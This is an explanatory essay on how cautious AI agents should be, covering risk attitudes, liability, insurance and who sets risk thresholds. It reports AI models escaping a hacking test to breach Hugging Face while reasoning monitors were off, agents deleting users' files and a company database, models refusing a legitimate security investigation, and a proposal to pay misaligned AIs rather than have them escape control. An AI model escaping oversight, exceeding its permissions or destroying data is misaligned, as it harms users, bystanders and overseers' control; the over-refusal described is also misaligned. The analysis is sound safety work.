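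Over 1,000 emergencies, gambling saves between 1,400 and 1,600 people about 97% of the time. A designer who chose the certain option would save about 500 fewer people to avoid a result that will practically never happen. Thoma concludes that agents standing in for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral in individual choices.

This argument is weaker when the gamble is only slightly better on average. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three, which averages 1.02 lives. Over 1,000 emergencies, that gamble still has about a one-in-three chance of saving fewer people than the certain option. That chance falls to 1% only after roughly 27,000 emergencies, and few rescue services will ever face so many.

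Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If designers copy individuals' caution, more people will almost certainly die in total. If they impose risk neutrality, agents will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone, and companies or governments will take over choices that people used to make for themselves. An agent cannot represent both sides, because they would want it to do different things in the same emergency.

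The rescue case is easier to decide from the point of view of the people in danger. Suppose one person is trapped at the first accident and three at the second, and nobody knows beforehand which of the four they will be. The certain option gives each a 25% chance of being saved, and the gamble gives each 37.5%. People who want to survive should prefer the gamble, however cautious they are. This reasoning fails if the same people always lose out, for example because they live somewhere remote and rescuers keep choosing larger accidents elsewhere.

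### When the gambles fail together

The table assumes that one failed rescue doesn't make another more likely. Suppose instead that all 1,000 decisions rely on the same flood map, which has a 50% chance of being right about which roads are open. Gambling then saves either 3,000 people or nobody. The average is still 1,500, but repeating the gamble doesn't reduce the risk.

Even a weak link between outcomes limits what averaging can do. If a single outcome has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ, and any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average over n choices is:

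σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

When outcomes are independent, ρ is zero and the spread shrinks towards zero as n grows. Otherwise it never falls below σ × √ρ. In the rescue case σ is 1.5 lives, so the average over 1,000 independent emergencies has a standard deviation of about 0.05 lives per emergency. With a correlation of 0.1 it is about 0.48, ten times as large, and adding more emergencies barely reduces it.

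Copies of one model will tend to make the same choice, but their results can still average out. If a thousand copies all gamble on unrelated accidents, they will still save about 1,500 people in total. The results don't average out when the gambles can all fail for the same reason, such as a wrong map or a software fault.

Linked failures leave each person's chance of rescue at 37.5%, but they can justify extra caution because some losses get disproportionately worse when they happen all at once. A company can compensate one customer a week for years, but it may go bankrupt if it owes thousands of them on the same day. A designer can therefore reasonably be risk-neutral about scattered errors and risk-averse about a fault that would affect every copy of the agent.

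### Copying the user or fixing the attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent for its user. A proxy agent represents the user and should copy their risk attitude. For example, an assistant that sends emails in someone's name represents them badly if it is much bolder or more timid than they are. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, so its developer sets its risk attitude or offers a few versions with different ones.

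Retirement funds work like off-the-shelf tools. In a comparison of hypothetical portfolios published by the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 grew to about $390,000 by 2014 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one. The worst loss was 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one. Savers can see those figures when they choose between the portfolios, but they aren't offered one made up entirely of stocks.

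Which design is better depends on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's pension and wins. The client was not harmed if they were cautious only to make sure of having enough money, but if they also minded having their savings gambled, they lost something they valued despite being richer. Most clients would probably sack the adviser, though some only because they expected the next gamble to fail.

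Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers owe users a duty of care even when users choose the agent's attitude to risk. Developers are negligent if they never test how their agent handles risk, and reckless if they find a serious danger and ignore it. They should also publish results that users can understand. For an agent that books travel, these might include the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports.

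Developers also have duties to everyone else, so Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend limits on the attitudes to risk that users can choose. A user could set an agent to take reckless risks that endanger other people. Even a cautious user's agent can harm others. For example, a self-driving car might speed if its owner is anxious never to be late. Agents that take more risks could also push people who don't use them to do the same. Traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, and cautious drivers have to go faster than they think safe to keep up. Agents that bid aggressively for flats or concert tickets could put similar pressure on cautious buyers.

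### Choosing for people whose attitude is unknown

A developer often doesn't know how cautious a user is, or has to choose one setting for many users. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that anyone in this position should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver discovers that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but can fix the belts and arrive late without asking, even if all of them would rather have taken the risk.

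Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious may end up with a smaller pension and has reason to complain. Giving more weight to losses than to missed gains is itself a form of risk aversion, so someone more willing to take risks has no independent reason to accept the principle.

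The carpool example is also persuasive partly because the safe choice takes the passengers only a few minutes longer. In the rescue case, the certain option saves half a life fewer on average than the risky one, and not knowing people's attitudes is a weak reason to accept that loss. Buchak's principle is therefore a sensible default when caution sacrifices little. For example, a customer-support agent that can't tell whether a merchant's problem is solved can leave the case open for another day. But waiting isn't cautious if the case involves a payment dispute that expires tonight.

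### The attitudes models already have

Language models have risk attitudes whether or not their developers chose them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between pairs of investments, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return. They then fitted the models' choices to a formula:

score = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²)

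A higher β means more caution. All twelve models were risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment has a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%. On these estimates, the Qwen model would choose the riskier investment and the Mistral model the safer one. A company that switched model suppliers could therefore change how much risk its agent takes without changing its instructions.

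The preferences also depended on details that shouldn't matter. When the two investments were identical, all but one of the models with publicly available weights leaned towards the one listed first. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. These effects could change a model's choice only when the options were nearly equal. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and some, such as GPT-4o, are now old. So a deployer can't assume the same figures apply to a current agent that plans before it acts, and would have to test that agent on its own tasks.

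### Training an agent to be cautious

Developers can change a model's risk attitude, at least for a narrow task. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and separately towards 0.0045. On choices it hadn't seen in training, the model's β was about 0.00009 after the first training run and 0.0046 after the second.

Other researchers have worked on reducing rare but harmful responses. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model to do better on the most difficult prompts instead of the average one, but the model's level of caution is fixed during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single model whose caution can be adjusted while it is in use. If that works for agents, a developer could let each user choose a level of caution without training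 a separate model for each level.

Models are harder to make cautious in situations unlike their training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained models to behave as if these were always in their instructions. The character would take a certain $40 over a coin toss for $100, but would give up a certain $5 for a 75% chance of $600. All four models could follow the description when given it as an instruction. After training, Google's two Gemma models followed it much better than the two Qwen models on standard questions.

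On questions in unfamiliar formats, the best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on sample answers. But the larger Gemma model became too cautious, and all four models became more likely to prefer small immediate rewards to larger later ones. A deployer who wants a careful agent might therefore get one that is also short-sighted.

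*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AI systems to be cautious about their own money and computing power. A system with goals its developers never intended might then accept modest pay instead of risking an attempt to escape human control. At the level of caution that Dhoot and colleagues aimed for, a system that estimated a 50% chance that rebellion would succeed and a 51% chance that people would keep their promise to pay would cooperate for about $394. Payment wouldn't work on a system that was almost certain its rebellion would succeed.

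The same attitude would be disastrous in an agent managing a customer's money. Such an agent would value a 50% chance of any prize, however large, at no more than about $69, so it would take $70 over a coin toss for $1 million. Forethought therefore wants systems to be cautious only about their own resources, and suggests paying them in ways that encourage risk-neutral choices for users, as hedge funds do with traders' bonuses. Training may not confine caution to a system's own resources. In the Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained, caution about the model's own money spread, more weakly, to choices about a user's money and about saving lives.

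### What users may set for themselves

Users have a good claim to decide how cautious an agent should be when they bear the losses themselves. Someone who would rather risk missing a flight than spend three hours at an airport should be able to tell the agent so. When the stakes are larger, as with a pension, the developer can still refuse to offer the most reckless settings.

This claim no longer applies when the losses fall on strangers. In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes causes fewer expected deaths, 0.002 instead of 0.003, but a risk-averse driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. The car's passenger is safe either way, so a personal risk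 setting would only let the passenger choose which strangers to endanger.

For harm to third parties, an agent should have the same risk attitude whoever is using it. Users shouldn't be able to change that attitude, even to make the agent more cautious, because a choice that protects one stranger can endanger another. The agent can be close to risk-neutral about small, unrelated errors that someone can put right, but it should be more cautious about irreversible harm and faults that many copies share.

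A risk-neutral agent can still be very careful. In the customer-support example, the break-even error rate fell from one in 360 to one in 1,800 once the company counted the merchant's loss as well as its own. If an account manager would catch the mistake, a risk-neutral agent that counts both losses should therefore ask for approval whenever it thinks the chance of error is above one in 1,800, which is five times as strict as the threshold for the company's loss alone.

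An account manager could then ask to see more closures than the agent would normally send, but couldn't tell it to ignore the merchant's loss. Merchants should have more freedom over their own cases. The company closes thousands of cases, so its losses average out, but a merchant with 20 cases a year may have one bad loss and nothing to balance it. This is another reason to let such merchants pay for a person to check each closure.

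## Who bears the risk that remains

When the customer-support agent wrongly closes a case, the company still saves its account manager ten seconds, but the merchant loses $160. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a way to examine such mismatches, which he developed with Hélène Hermansson. The analyst sorts people into three roles: those a risk could harm, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. One person can hold several roles. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations, such as a decision-maker who benefits from a risk that only other people face.

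On a fast city street, drivers save time while people on foot face most of the danger. Engineers and politicians set the speed limit, and drivers also influence it if the city follows the operating speed rule, because engineers then measure how fast they drive. Someone who drives to work and walks at lunch gets both the benefit and the risk, which makes the arrangement fairer. But about 8% of American households have no car, and children can't drive.

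The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, estimates that drivers killed about 7,100 pedestrians in the United States in 2024, slightly fewer than in 2023 but over 70% more than in 2009. New vehicles weigh more than 4,300 pounds on average, about a third more than in the early 1980s. The economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer estimated in 2014 that an extra 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle raises the risk of a death in the car it hits by 47%. Extra weight matters less to a pedestrian, because even a light car weighs about 20 times as much as a person. Height matters more, and IIHS found that vehicles with hoods over 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian in a crash than low vehicles with sloping hoods. The buyer of a tall, heavy truck is therefore better protected, while other people bear the extra danger.

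The company with the customer-support agent is like the truck buyer. It chooses the settings and saves staff time, while merchants face the wrong closures. Merchants may get faster replies in return, but they didn't choose the exchange and may not know that an agent handles their cases. The developer also makes decisions that affect merchants, though from further away, and its training choices affect every company that uses the model.

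### Two incidents from July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when the models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had run the test without the filters it applies to released products, to measure the models' full ability. Hugging Face had no part in that decision and didn't know about the test.

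OpenAI had also left its monitoring of the models' written reasoning switched off for these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed models reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand what this meant.

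The intruders reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff worked around the clock with outside specialists to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models for the analysis, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI's models also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident.

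OpenAI says it also faced significant costs and delays because it paused some training and moved staff to security work. None of that money went to Hugging Face. According to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what its models did and to commit $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27.

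The roles were less clearly divided in the other incident. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that month, some users reported that it had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the investor Matt Shumer lost almost everything on his Mac and the developer Bruno Lemos lost data from a live database. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, as saying that deletions were most common when users had enabled full access and were running the agent without its protections.

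Shumer acknowledged using full access. He chose the setting, stood to benefit from it and suffered the loss, so under the three-role analysis his case is much less troubling than the Hugging Face case. If Lemos's database held customers' records, however, those customers bore a risk they had no part in choosing.

OpenAI had made choices as well. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published at the model's release, disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended, though still at low rates. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be careful with users' data, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead. Users could have learned about the tendency from the system card, but few people read one before changing a setting. Sottiaux also accepted that the deletions shouldn't have happened even with full access. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges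 GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised more safeguards and said it would guide users towards safer settings. At least one user recovered from backups, but those without them had to absorb the loss.

### When it is fair to put strangers at risk

AI agents can harm people who never interact with them. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. TechRound reports that customers arrived to collect cars and staff couldn't find their bookings. These customers hadn't chosen PocketOS or its agent. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours before PocketOS's cloud provider recovered the data.

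The view that nobody may put another person at risk without their consent is hard to apply to a service like PocketOS. It could have asked its rental companies, but it had no practical way to ask everyone who might book a car. Requiring consent would also give each renter a veto, and if one in 1,000 refused, a service with 100,000 renters would face 100 refusals. A deployer could instead ask whether a reasonable renter would agree, but it would then be answering on the renter's behalf while having its own interest in the answer.

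A strict right not to face risk from others would forbid most of ordinary life. Nobody could drive, cook in a block of flats or board a bus with a cold, since each has some chance of seriously harming a stranger. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff discuss this problem in a 2012 survey of the philosophy of risk. Permitting any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would allow ordinary life to go on, but a few people could then bear all the harm. Philosophers have therefore looked for a rule between the two.

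Compensation may make some of the remaining risk acceptable to the people who bear it. If PocketOS paid every stranded renter for a taxi and a replacement car, most would have little reason to complain. But payment can't restore a life or make a leaked medical record private again. Victims also need to know what happened before they can claim compensation. A merchant who never learns that an agent closed a case can't ask for $160. And if payment made any harm acceptable, a rich company could endanger people without their consent as long as it paid them.

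Hansson suggests that people may expose one another to danger if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits everyone it exposes. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, and both get to travel. Someone who only walks benefits less from this system, so they have a claim to slower traffic or safer crossings.

The exchange between deployers and strangers is less equal. A car renter doesn't run agents that might delete PocketOS's data. The renter may pay slightly less for a car because software companies use agents, and may gain from many other agents over a lifetime. A deployer could cite such gains to excuse almost anything, since nearly everyone gains something from technology. Hansson's condition that the system be fair rules out the worst abuses of this argument. An agent that saves each customer a dollar a year but repeatedly shuts the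 same small group out of their accounts would fail that condition, however large the total saving.

For small, recoverable losses, the fair exchange is the most workable of these rules, and prompt compensation can help make it fair. Consent matters more as the possible harm grows and the people facing it become easier to identify. When people can't consent, whoever decides for them has more reason to take precautions. OpenAI couldn't have asked every company on the internet for consent to its hacking tests, but that was a poor reason to run them with less monitoring than it had available.

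### What contracts and courts cover

Vendors' contracts leave much of the loss with the customer. OpenAI's standard American terms for individuals have capped its liability at $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater, which comes to $240 for someone on a $20-a-month plan. Vendors' terms for businesses usually also cap liability based on fees, and often require the customer to cover the vendor's costs if outsiders sue over how the customer used the product.

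A stranger hasn't signed these terms, so the cap doesn't bind them. But claims for their losses often have to pass through a chain of contracts. A stranded renter can ask the rental company for a refund, the rental company can claim from PocketOS, and PocketOS can claim from its suppliers. A cap in any of these contracts can stop the loss from reaching the company whose decision caused it.

Strangers can also sue for negligence. They usually have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard and caused their loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of a reasonable standard:

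failure to take a precaution is negligent if cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

This is the same comparison as in a cost-benefit analysis, except that the court makes it after the harm has occurred. In the Hugging Face case, a claimant could point out that OpenAI already had a monitoring system and that OpenAI says the current version would have raised the alarm in time. OpenAI could answer that Hugging Face's security flaws contributed to the damage, and many courts would reduce the award for that.

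Negligence law has a large gap in its coverage of harm caused by agents. In American and English law, people who lose only money, without injury or property damage, usually can't recover it from a stranger. A renter who misses a wedding because their booking vanished has probably lost only money. Courts also disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

Under a California law that took effect in 2026, defendants can no longer escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A claimant still has to prove everything else. The plaintiff in the lawsuit Lotz describes is a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, rather than Hugging Face. The group accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and wants a court order against further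 unauthorised access to other people's computers. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the group wins, the order could change how OpenAI runs its tests, but it wouldn't repay anyone for July's work.

Under product liability law, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends this rule to software, including AI systems, for products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence the court has ordered it to disclose, or if a defect is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. Makers can't use their contracts to exclude this liability.

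The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data, but only for individuals, and not for property or data they use professionally. Someone in Europe who lost family photographs to a future coding agent could claim, although a court might reduce the award if they had switched off the protections. A developer who lost a company database could not claim, nor could Hugging Face or the merchant. The directive also doesn't cover financial loss without other damage. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, so those claims still depend on national law.

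American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. But most product liability law in the United States and Europe does not cover the most common harms from office agents, such as wasted time and missed payments.

### How unpaid harm loosens a threshold

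A deployer that doesn't pay for a harm has no financial reason to count it. For the customer-support company, confirming a closure costs about 11 cents of staff time, a wrong closure costs the company $40, and the merchant loses $160. If the company ends up paying a share *s* of the merchant's loss, the error rate at which it breaks even is:

break-even error rate = $0.11 ÷ ($40 + *s* × $160)

| Share of merchants' losses the company pays | Break-even error rate | Extra wrong closures allowed per 100,000 |
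|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 360 | 278 |
| 5% | 1 in 432 | 231 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,080 | 93 |
| All | 1 in 1,800 | 56 |

The share the company pays is likely to be small, partly because few merchants would hire a lawyer over $160. Suppose half the affected merchants discover the mistake, a fifth of those make a claim, and the company pays each claimant half of what it owes. The company then pays 5% of the total losses. If it considered only its own costs, it would allow more than four times as many wrong closures as a company that paid for all the losses.

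Courts could in principle make up for the missing claims by raising the award. If only 5% of losses lead to payment, damages of 20 times the loss, or $3,200 for each $160, would give the company the right incentive, but judges seldom award such multiples for an honest mistake. Merchants can group their claims, and regulators can impose fines, but both take years and neither helps much if the mistakes are hard to discover.

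The company could itself correct the incentive by notifying merchants of every closure and paying a fixed $160 for each one that turns out to be wrong, without asking for proof of loss. If merchants then caught half the wrong closures, the company's break-even rate would be one in 1,080. Some companies already have a commercial reason to do something like this, because merchants who lose money may take their business elsewhere, but that reason doesn't apply when the people harmed aren't customers.

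Evidence from roads suggests that liability affects behaviour. Some American states adopted no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and have less right to sue the other driver. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that this reduction in liability increased road deaths by about 6%. Drivers also have a reason to be careful apart from liability, because they risk their own lives, so liability might have a stronger effect on a company whose agent endangers only other people.

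Liability can also make a threshold too strict. A hospital that uses an ambulance dispatch agent may have to pay damages if the agent's mistakes kill patients, but it usually pays nothing if patients die because it kept a slower process. Its lawyers might therefore reject an agent that would save lives overall.

### Losses larger than the company

A company can't pay more in damages than it has, which weakens its incentive to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell described this effect in 1986, and lawyers call it the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a startup with $5 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, and a precaution costing $200,000 would prevent all of it. But the startup can lose at most $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000 and it saves money by skipping the precaution.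 The precaution would save the startup money only if it had more than $20 million to lose. If the accident happens, the victims will share what is left of the company, usually after its secured lenders are paid.

Insurance can fix both problems if it covers the whole $50 million. An insurer would charge at least $500,000 a year for the risk, so the startup would save money by taking the precaution and asking for a lower premium. This works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Otherwise the startup pays the same premium with or without the precaution, and has less reason to be careful than if it were uninsured.

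Many insurers have been limiting their cover for this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, applying to almost any use of AI, for several types of policy. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

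Other firms have begun selling insurance for AI. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. An auditor whose partners must pay for failures has good reason to look hard for them. But liability insurance pays only what the deployer legally owes, so premiums won't reflect the merchant's uncollected $160 or the renter's missed wedding.

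Since the 1930s, Britain has required drivers to carry insurance for injuries they cause to other people. This cover has no upper limit, and a fund paid for by insurers compensates the victims of uninsured drivers. If a self-driving car causes a crash, its insurer must pay the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or someone else was at fault. A similar rule for agents would spare the stranded renter from tracing a mistake through four companies.

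Compulsory insurance can achieve little when the required amount is low, as it is for American drivers. California requires drivers to carry $30,000 of cover for one person's injury or death, about 0.2% of the $14.2 million value the federal government puts on preventing a death. About one in seven American drivers has no insurance. Compulsory cover for agents would need a minimum related to the harm they could do, and insurers would have to price it without the decades of crash records that car insurers have. If insurers refused to cover a type of agent, nobody could lawfully deploy it, which would give them a large say over what risk is acceptable.

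The largest losses may exceed even an insurer's assets. American nuclear operators carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident all of them would have to pay into a shared fund of roughly $16 billion. If the damage exceeded that, victims would depend on Congress for the rest. AI developers have no such fund. If a developer with $10 billion in assets caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 1% of it, and compensation would be impossible if the harm were human extinction.

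## Who should set the threshold

In the United States, several bodies can help set a single speed limit. State legislatures set default limits for whole classes of road, such as 25 mph in business districts. Schroeder and colleagues explain that these defaults generally apply even without a sign. Road authorities can set a higher or lower limit for a particular stretch, but only after an engineering study and within any bounds the legislature has set.

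Local politicians also have a say. According to TxDOT, the Texas transportation department, a county's commissioners can change a speed limit they consider unreasonable or unsafe, except on state highways. For some rural highways without improved shoulders, they can ask a state commission for a lower limit. The commission must consider local opinion and can approve the request without an engineering study.

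This division makes sense because each body lacks something the decision requires. Legislators answer to voters for how they balance speed and safety, but they can't inspect every street. Engineers can, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how much travel time people should give up to save a life. Residents know where children cross, but they may care little about people driving through.

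### The Welsh default

On September 17, 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on roads with street lamps from 30 to 20 mph. The length of road with a 20 mph limit rose from about 870 km to 13,000 km. The Labour Party had promised the change in its 2021 manifesto (Price, 2024, *Senedd to debate record breaking 20mph petition today*). The Senedd, the Welsh parliament, approved it in July 2022, even though it failed an ordinary cost-benefit test. The government's own appraisal had put the net cost at about £4.5 billion over 30 years, mainly because of longer journeys.

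The Senedd petition *We want the Welsh Government to rescind and remove the disastrous 20mph* received 469,571 signatures, equal to about 15% of the Welsh population. According to the Chepstow Beacon, no Senedd petition had ever attracted more. Lee Waters, the former minister who had introduced the 20mph limit, told the Senedd that the law had saved lives but admitted to mistakes, "particularly in not doing genuine consultation in communities".

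In July 2024 the Welsh Government (2024) published new guidance, written with local councils after a national listening programme. The default stayed at 20 mph, but councils could return more roads to 30 mph. The Welsh Government advises against 30 mph within 100 metres' walk of a school or hospital, or where more than 20 homes or shops per kilometre face the road. Councils can depart from the guidance if they justify their decision. The Welsh Government also advises them not to assume that a road without past collisions is safe at 30 mph, since fast traffic may have deterred people from walking there.

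The council of Ynys Môn (Anglesey) considered 25 proposals to restore 30 mph limits and approved 22, according to Bro Radio's *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*. It had replaced nearly 700 signs before the 20 mph default took effect, and the opposition party Reform UK called this a waste of money. Earlier consultation might have kept some of those roads at 30 mph from the start. By October 2026 Plaid Cymru had replaced Labour in government, but the Senedd still voted 51 to 37 against Reform's motion to scrap the default.

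The early casualty figures favour the new limit. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compares recorded collisions in the second quarter of 2023 with those in the last quarter of 2024, using averages over four quarters:

| Roads | Wales | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 mph | −22.5% | −4.7% | +1.5% |
| All other limits | −0.2% | −1.3% | −7.4% |

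The large fall in Wales was on the group of roads where the limit had changed, and neither England nor Scotland had a similar fall. Some traffic may have moved to other roads, but nobody publishes official traffic counts by speed limit.

Later figures are harder to interpret. The Welsh Government counted 1,469 collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2022 but 2% more than in 2024. *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports 378 casualties from April to June 2026, compared with 584 in the same months of 2023. In the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, the deputy transport minister calls the latest figures further evidence for the limit. But nearly half of the fall in casualties since 2023 came in the last year, long after the limit changed, when casualties fell 20% both on these roads and on all Welsh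 roads. Something other than the new limit probably explains much of the recent improvement.

There are too few deaths to settle the question. Wales had 96 road deaths in 2022, 84 in 2024 and 91 in 2025, and only 19 of those 91 were on 20 mph roads. The *OSR explainer* from the Office for Statistics Regulation, Britain's statistics watchdog, recommends comparing three years of collisions before the change with three years after it. The final official evaluation is due in 2029.

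Drivers seem to have benefited as well as pedestrians. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers after Wales’s 20mph* (2026) reports that about 400 fewer drivers and passengers were killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. The people who lost time were therefore often the ones who became safer, so the limit is easier to defend than one that slowed drivers only to protect others.

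### What makes a threshold legitimate

The Welsh limit was lawful and probably prevented injuries, but many people still thought the government had imposed it unfairly. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin took up a similar problem in health care, asking when patients should accept an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment even if they disagree with it. Their answer, which they called accountability for reasonableness, requires the insurer to publish its reasons, which must be ones that fair-minded people would consider relevant. Patients must be able to appeal, the insurer must revise its decisions when new evidence appears, and someone must enforce these conditions.

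Whoever sets a risk threshold for AI agents should have legal authority to do so, publish their reasons, hear from the people exposed to the harm, allow appeals, and revise the threshold in response to evidence.

Legal authority matters more here than in Daniels and Sabin's case, because patients usually have a contract with their insurer, while the car renters stranded by PocketOS's agent had none with the company that chose the agent's settings. A company can decide how much of its own money to risk, but it has no comparable right to decide how much danger strangers should face, so that decision needs the backing of someone who answers to the public.

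Published reasons allow outsiders to check what a threshold leaves out, such as the merchants' losses in the customer-support example.

The Welsh case suggests that consultation should be added to Daniels and Sabin's conditions. Residents and bus operators could have told ministers which roads were unsuitable for 20 mph before councils put up the signs. Consultation also has to reach people who wouldn't otherwise speak up, because a driver annoyed by a slower journey is more likely to sign a petition than a child who can now walk to school.

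Appeals correct a general rule where it gives the wrong result in a particular case, as councils did on Ynys Môn. If an agent has closed a merchant's payment dispute, a useful appeal lets the merchant reach a person who can reopen the case before the deadline.

Revision works best when the people measuring a policy's results didn't choose the policy. The Welsh public can compare the minister's account of the casualty figures with advice from an independent regulator, but people who want to know whether an AI developer has stayed within its own limits often have only the developer's account.

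A fair process can still produce a bad threshold. If Welsh ministers had consulted properly in 2022, opponents might have persuaded them to abandon the limit, and more people would probably have been hurt. But meeting these conditions gives people who disagree a reason to comply while they argue for a change, and makes mistakes easier to find.

### Leaving it to experts or markets

Some scholars would give the public less influence, because its fears often don't match the size of the risks. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 American life-saving measures and estimated that spending the same money more cost-effectively could save about 60,000 more lives a year, roughly doubling the number saved. Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, proposed in 1993 that a small group of career officials should set priorities across agencies, with enough independence to resist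 political pressure.

This is a good argument for letting experts decide how to save the most lives with a given budget. It is weaker when people disagree about what to count, as they do about traffic engineers leaving pedestrians out of the speed surveys.

Markets would let merchants choose their own limits, so nobody would have to set one for everyone. Merchants who worried about wrong closures could pay for a human check or move to a more careful company. This works if they know the error rate and can switch companies. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could bargain their way to an efficient level of harm if bargaining cost nothing, but PocketOS couldn't have bargained with people who hadn't yet booked a car.

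### Who decides about AI now

Developers of the most capable models write their own thresholds. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gives 12 companies' frameworks overall scores from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them.

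SaferAI adapted its criteria from industries with decades of practice, and it graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

Several companies also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released. If a rival's model already helps attackers, a developer can argue that its own model adds little risk. When every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep growing without anyone exceeding a limit.

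A company can also drop a category of risk from its policy. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's earlier safety policy described dangerous cyber capabilities but left the exact threshold undecided. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the category. The practical change may have been small, because Anthropic had never set a firm limit and continued to test for these capabilities, but it didn't need any outside body's agreement. Anterola and colleagues argue for common minimum thresholds, with companies free to set stricter ones, because otherwise a company with strict safeguards comes under pressure to match weaker competitors.

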